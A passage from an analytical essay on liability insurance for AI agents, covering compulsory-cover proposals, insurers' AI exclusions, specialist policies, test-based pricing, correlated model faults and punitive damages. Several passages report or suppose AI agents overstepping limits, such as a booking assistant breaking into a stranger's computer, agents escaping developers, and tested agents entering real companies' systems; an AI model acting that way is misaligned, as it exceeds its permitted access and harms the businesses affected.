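It also removes the deployer's liability. If a hospital contractor dismissed the engineers who checked its agent's work and a catastrophe followed, the developer's insurer would pay and the contractor would owe nothing. Trout cites research suggesting that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That may be true of a model that escapes from its developer, but many of today's agents are safer when the deployer supervises them.

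His definition might depend on the money lost, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat, or the people and infrastructure affected. The phrase "easily could have" would cause the most disputes. OpenAI's lawyers would say that the Hugging Face break-in was a contained mishap, and the victims' lawyers would say that hundreds of escaped agents could easily have done far worse. The nuclear definition avoids this argument because it requires actual or probable damage.

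Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm through inspections, premiums and refusals to insure than they cause by making insured companies careless. He expects the largest benefit where companies can't pay for the harm they do, underestimate rare disasters, or cut corners to beat their competitors. He sees much less benefit for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. He therefore wants to require only a few major developers to buy insurance, and only against catastrophes. A single specialist insurer would sell it, ideally a mutual owned by the developers.

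He would also bar pure captives. A captive is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. It can satisfy a legal requirement on paper, but nobody outside the business has money at stake or a reason to inspect it. The ban would matter because OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives.

Requiring only a handful of named developers to carry insurance would largely avoid the question of what an agent is. It would also do nothing for the fitness studio's owner, since the booking assistant is neither a frontier model nor a catastrophic risk. The results from petrol stations suggest that Trout may dismiss small accidents too quickly, at least where the victim is a stranger and the company can't pay.

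### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Most businesses that use AI agents have never bought insurance for them. Their general policies don't mention AI and so may cover it by default, which the industry calls "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent in March 2026.

Insurers have started to remove coverage for AI-related harm. The Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional clauses that exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI from liability policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that Verisk was drafting more for agents by July.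 CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI in the United States and are "regulating by withdrawal".

The evidence shows that insurers want the option to withdraw, but not how many have used it. State regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April, according to CSIS. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of over 41%, with under 1% refused, so its count presumably includes many undecided requests. AIG filed for an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a Verisk vice-president said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the clauses. A lawyer interviewed for the same article expects rapid adoption, but thinks some insurers will hold back because customers may prefer a competitor's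 policy.

The exclusions would also affect the fitness studio less than they seem to. Standard general liability policies cover injury and damage to physical property, and for about twenty years most have not counted electronic records as physical property. A claim for corrupted records is more likely to fall under a cyber or professional liability policy.

Cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying their wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The difficult case for them is an agent that a company deliberately lets into its network and that then exposes private data, because the loss involves no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access. CSIS adds that some policies may not pay if they define a "user" as an employee or contractor.

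A few specialists do sell cover for AI.

| Seller | What the policy pays for | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Losses from AI agents that meet its own standard | $50m |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs, breaches of regulation | $25m |
| Munich Re | A model that misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | Not published |
| Testudo | Claims over generative AI that a business bought from a vendor | Not published |
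| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement and EU fines, for companies with their own models | Not published |

Most premiums are not public. Trout and colleagues call the policies expensive and often narrow. In a survey they cite, over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to cover generative AI. Trout and colleagues also think policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if insurers share data and agree on standards.

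The Munich Re policy uses almost no definitions, because the insurer and the customer agree in advance on a number the system must reach. That works for software that screens mortgage applications, where errors are easy to recognise. It would be harder to set such a target for everything a booking assistant must not do on a stranger's computer.

AIUC sells insurance to companies that pass an audit against its standard, AIUC-1, which it updates every quarter. Certification depends on results in standard tests, such as how often the system gives false answers. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives, including the international standard ISO 42001, and find that none of the three sets a pass mark. Three of the report's writers work for AIUC, as they disclose. The comparison seems fair on this point, because a system can meet a management standard and still perform badly.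 But a company that both writes the standard and sells the insurance may be tempted to make the test easier when sales are slow.

### How the policies define AI

Like legislators, insurers face the problem of defining AI, which they have to do both to exclude it from policies and to sell cover for it.

| Wording | What it describes | The booking assistant? | A statistical sales forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
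| Verisk exclusion | Systems trained on data that can create "content or responses" | Yes | Arguable |
| Berkley exclusion | Machine-based systems that infer from inputs how to produce outputs | Yes | Possibly |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Almost the same as Berkley | Yes | Possibly |
| Trout and colleagues | Systems built on large language models that plan and act with little or no oversight | Yes, unless users approve each step | No |
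| AIUC's chief executive, in 2025 | Systems that decide and act without constant human oversight | Yes, unless someone watches constantly | No |

The definitions in the exclusions are broad because each gap could cost the insurer money. Trout and colleagues point out that Verisk's wording puts a chatbot that waits for the next question in the same class as an agent that carries out a plan. The wording may also cover systems that few people would call generative AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a camera system that wrongly passes a whole run of defective goods. An insurer could argue that "pass" is a response.

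Berkley's exclusion is broader still. Its definition of AI resembles one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote for use in legislation, and Reuters (2025) notes that even a statistical model might meet it. The clause also applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI. CSIS objects that a defendant could therefore lose cover just because the complaint mentions AI. Claimants will probably learn to leave AI out of their complaints, since they are more likely to be paid if the defendant is insured.

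A company that loses cover under one definition and buys it back under another may find that some harms fall under neither policy. For example, its general policy might have the Verisk exclusion and its specialist policy might cover "agents". If its chatbot, which takes no actions, gives a customer dangerous instructions about a gas heater, the general insurer can argue that the harm came from generative AI, and the specialist insurer can argue that a chatbot isn't an agent. American courts usually read an unclear exclusion against the insurer that wrote it, which may help the company. No leading court decision had interpreted the new exclusions by July 2026.

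If the law requires insurance for deployment, an insurer's definition could also decide whether a product is legal. Legislators would then have to write the minimum wording themselves or leave it to Verisk.

### Pricing without a record of losses

Insurers normally base prices on past claims, and AI agents have produced few. CSIS describes losses from false AI output that range from a few hundred dollars for Air Canada to $25 million for the engineering firm Arup, which fraudsters deceived with fake video of its executives. An average of such different losses is of little use in predicting the next claim.

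Trout and colleagues answer that old claims would be a poor guide because the systems change every few months. They would have insurers test each system instead, using ordinary tasks to estimate how often it fails and deliberate attacks to find out how badly. Agents are easier to test than fuel tanks, since a tester can run an agent thousands of times in a day. The tester needs about 30,000 errands without a break-in to be 95% confident that the agent breaks into a computer on fewer than one errand in 10,000. But that estimate is reliable only if the simulated errands resemble the real ones. Anthropic's agents got into real companies' systems during tests because someone had left an internet connection open, which no simulation of normal use would have included.

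The method is weakest for catastrophes. Nuclear insurers price rare accidents by modelling how each safety system might fail, and Trout expects AI insurers to do something similar. The first estimates will be rough, because nobody understands why a model breaks into a computer nearly as well as engineers understand why a valve fails.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry about insuring AI is exaggerated. According to CSIS, they argue that existing policies already cover some AI claims and that a separate market will grow, as it did for cyber risks. That seems likely for ordinary accidents. But cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and if AI insurance takes as long, a law making cover compulsory next year would take effect well before the market had matured.

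### One fault and a thousand claims

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance a year of a full claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and it would pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. Then suppose all the deployers use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in it harms all their customers at once. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion in the year the fault causes harm. Three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses deploy, according to Trout and colleagues, so the second case may be closer to the truth.

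They recommend that insurers exclude losses from faults in the underlying model for now. This would make ordinary policies easier to sell, but it would defeat much of the purpose of compulsory cover. If a booking assistant breaks into a studio's software, the cause is probably the model's own behaviour. The deployer's insurer would then refuse to pay, and the deployer has only $15,000 to cover the loss.

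A legislature could instead make the developer insure against faults in the model and the deployer insure against faults in how it sets up the model. Someone would then have to determine which kind of fault caused each accident. Trout and colleagues admit that this is often impossible without good logs.

For larger disasters, CSIS favours layers of cover like those in the Price-Anderson Act. In a sketch it describes, private insurers would pay the first $500 million or so, an industry-funded pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that. CSIS explains that the copy would be imperfect because a reactor accident happens in one place and officials know where all the reactors are, whereas a fault in a model could appear in thousands of businesses at once. Legislators would have to specify in the statute whether that counted as one accident or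 thousands. Insurers fought over this kind of question after the attacks on the World Trade Center, with billions of dollars at stake.

### What cyber insurers did not check

Insurers could also collect premiums without making anyone safer. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that this largely happened in cyber insurance. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security, and rarely held customers to their answers. They also routinely paid customers' ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks.

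This is probably the best evidence against relying on insurers, because cyber risk resembles AI risk much more than a leaking tank does. CSIS replies that cyber insurers never had a way to see inside their customers' systems, and that governments could license independent inspectors to examine AI systems for insurers. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS research, developed the idea of licensed inspectors. AI companies may also be easier to monitor, because agents leave logs. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in 2026, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

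Better data won't help if a strict insurer loses its customers to a lenient one. Trout would solve this with a single insurer, which has no competitors to lose them to. He again draws his evidence from nuclear power, where the reactor owners' mutual insurer requires its members to join an industry body that inspects their plants. Trout says this body once told a company's board about warnings its managers had ignored, and the chief executive lost his job. That is stronger supervision than most regulators manage, but the industry has only about a hundred reactors, and their owners, unlike AI developers, don't compete to build something more powerful each year.

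### A private veto

A single insurer could also decide which AI companies may exist. Even with several insurers, a company that all of them refuse has to stop operating. CSIS compares this with the 2012 sanctions, when Western governments kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their insurance. It concedes that there is something uncomfortable about letting private firms set safety standards, since voters can't remove those firms and the firms don't have to consider the public's interests.

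Insurers may also refuse to cover agents that do much more good than harm, because they pay if an agent causes harm and receive nothing if it cures a disease. A minister who refused such an agent would at least have to defend the decision in public. The usual reply is that statutes on new technology are often out of date when they pass, whereas a company refused by one insurer can try another or improve its product. That reply is good for the booking assistant but much weaker for a frontier developer that needs $10 billion of cover from the only insurer that sells it. Legislators could reduce the problem by letting refused companies appeal to a regulator, but the regulator would then be deciding which systems to allow.

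### Punitive damages that a company may not insure

Near-miss damages and compulsory insurance, the two main tools in Weil's proposal, can also conflict, because near-miss damages are punitive and insurance may not cover them. Courts in California and New York don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages for their own conduct, because a punishment is supposed to hurt the wrongdoer, but Delaware's courts do. Even where such cover is legal, a policy may exclude it. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that Verisk's 2026 package included a new exclusion for punitive damages alongside its AI exclusions.

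Suppose a developer worth $400 million has a 1% chance each year of a near miss that would lead to a $2 billion award, and could remove that risk for $10 million a year. If it can't insure against the award, it can lose at most $400 million, so its expected loss is $4 million a year and it leaves the risk in place. If it must insure, the insurer expects to pay out $20 million a year and charges at least that much unless the developer removes the risk. The developer then spends the $10 million, provided the insurer can verify that it has done so. A ban on insuring such awards, though meant to make the punishment hurt, therefore weakens the deterrent for a company that can't pay the full award.

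Weil and colleagues expect insurers to cover liabilities from near misses, which would require a change in the law in some states. The case for a change is reasonable, because Weil would award these damages even when a company had not acted with malice or recklessness, and there is less reason to insist that a careful company pay them itself. Many states already let companies insure against damages that punish them only for what an employee did. A company might argue that its AI agent resembles an employee, though no court has clearly decided this. A statute that created near-miss damages could explicitly allow companies to insure against them.

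Insurers might still decline to cover punitive awards, because the largest ones under Weil's formula would exceed any policy they sell. Money set aside for punitive awards also can't pay the victims of ordinary accidents. Trout would leave uninsurable risks to government reinsurance or indemnity. If the government charged each developer a yearly fee for this, the developer would pay for the risk before any near miss, and nobody would need to insure punitive awards. Each year, officials would then have to estimate every model's chance of causing a catastrophe, including models that had never harmed anyone.
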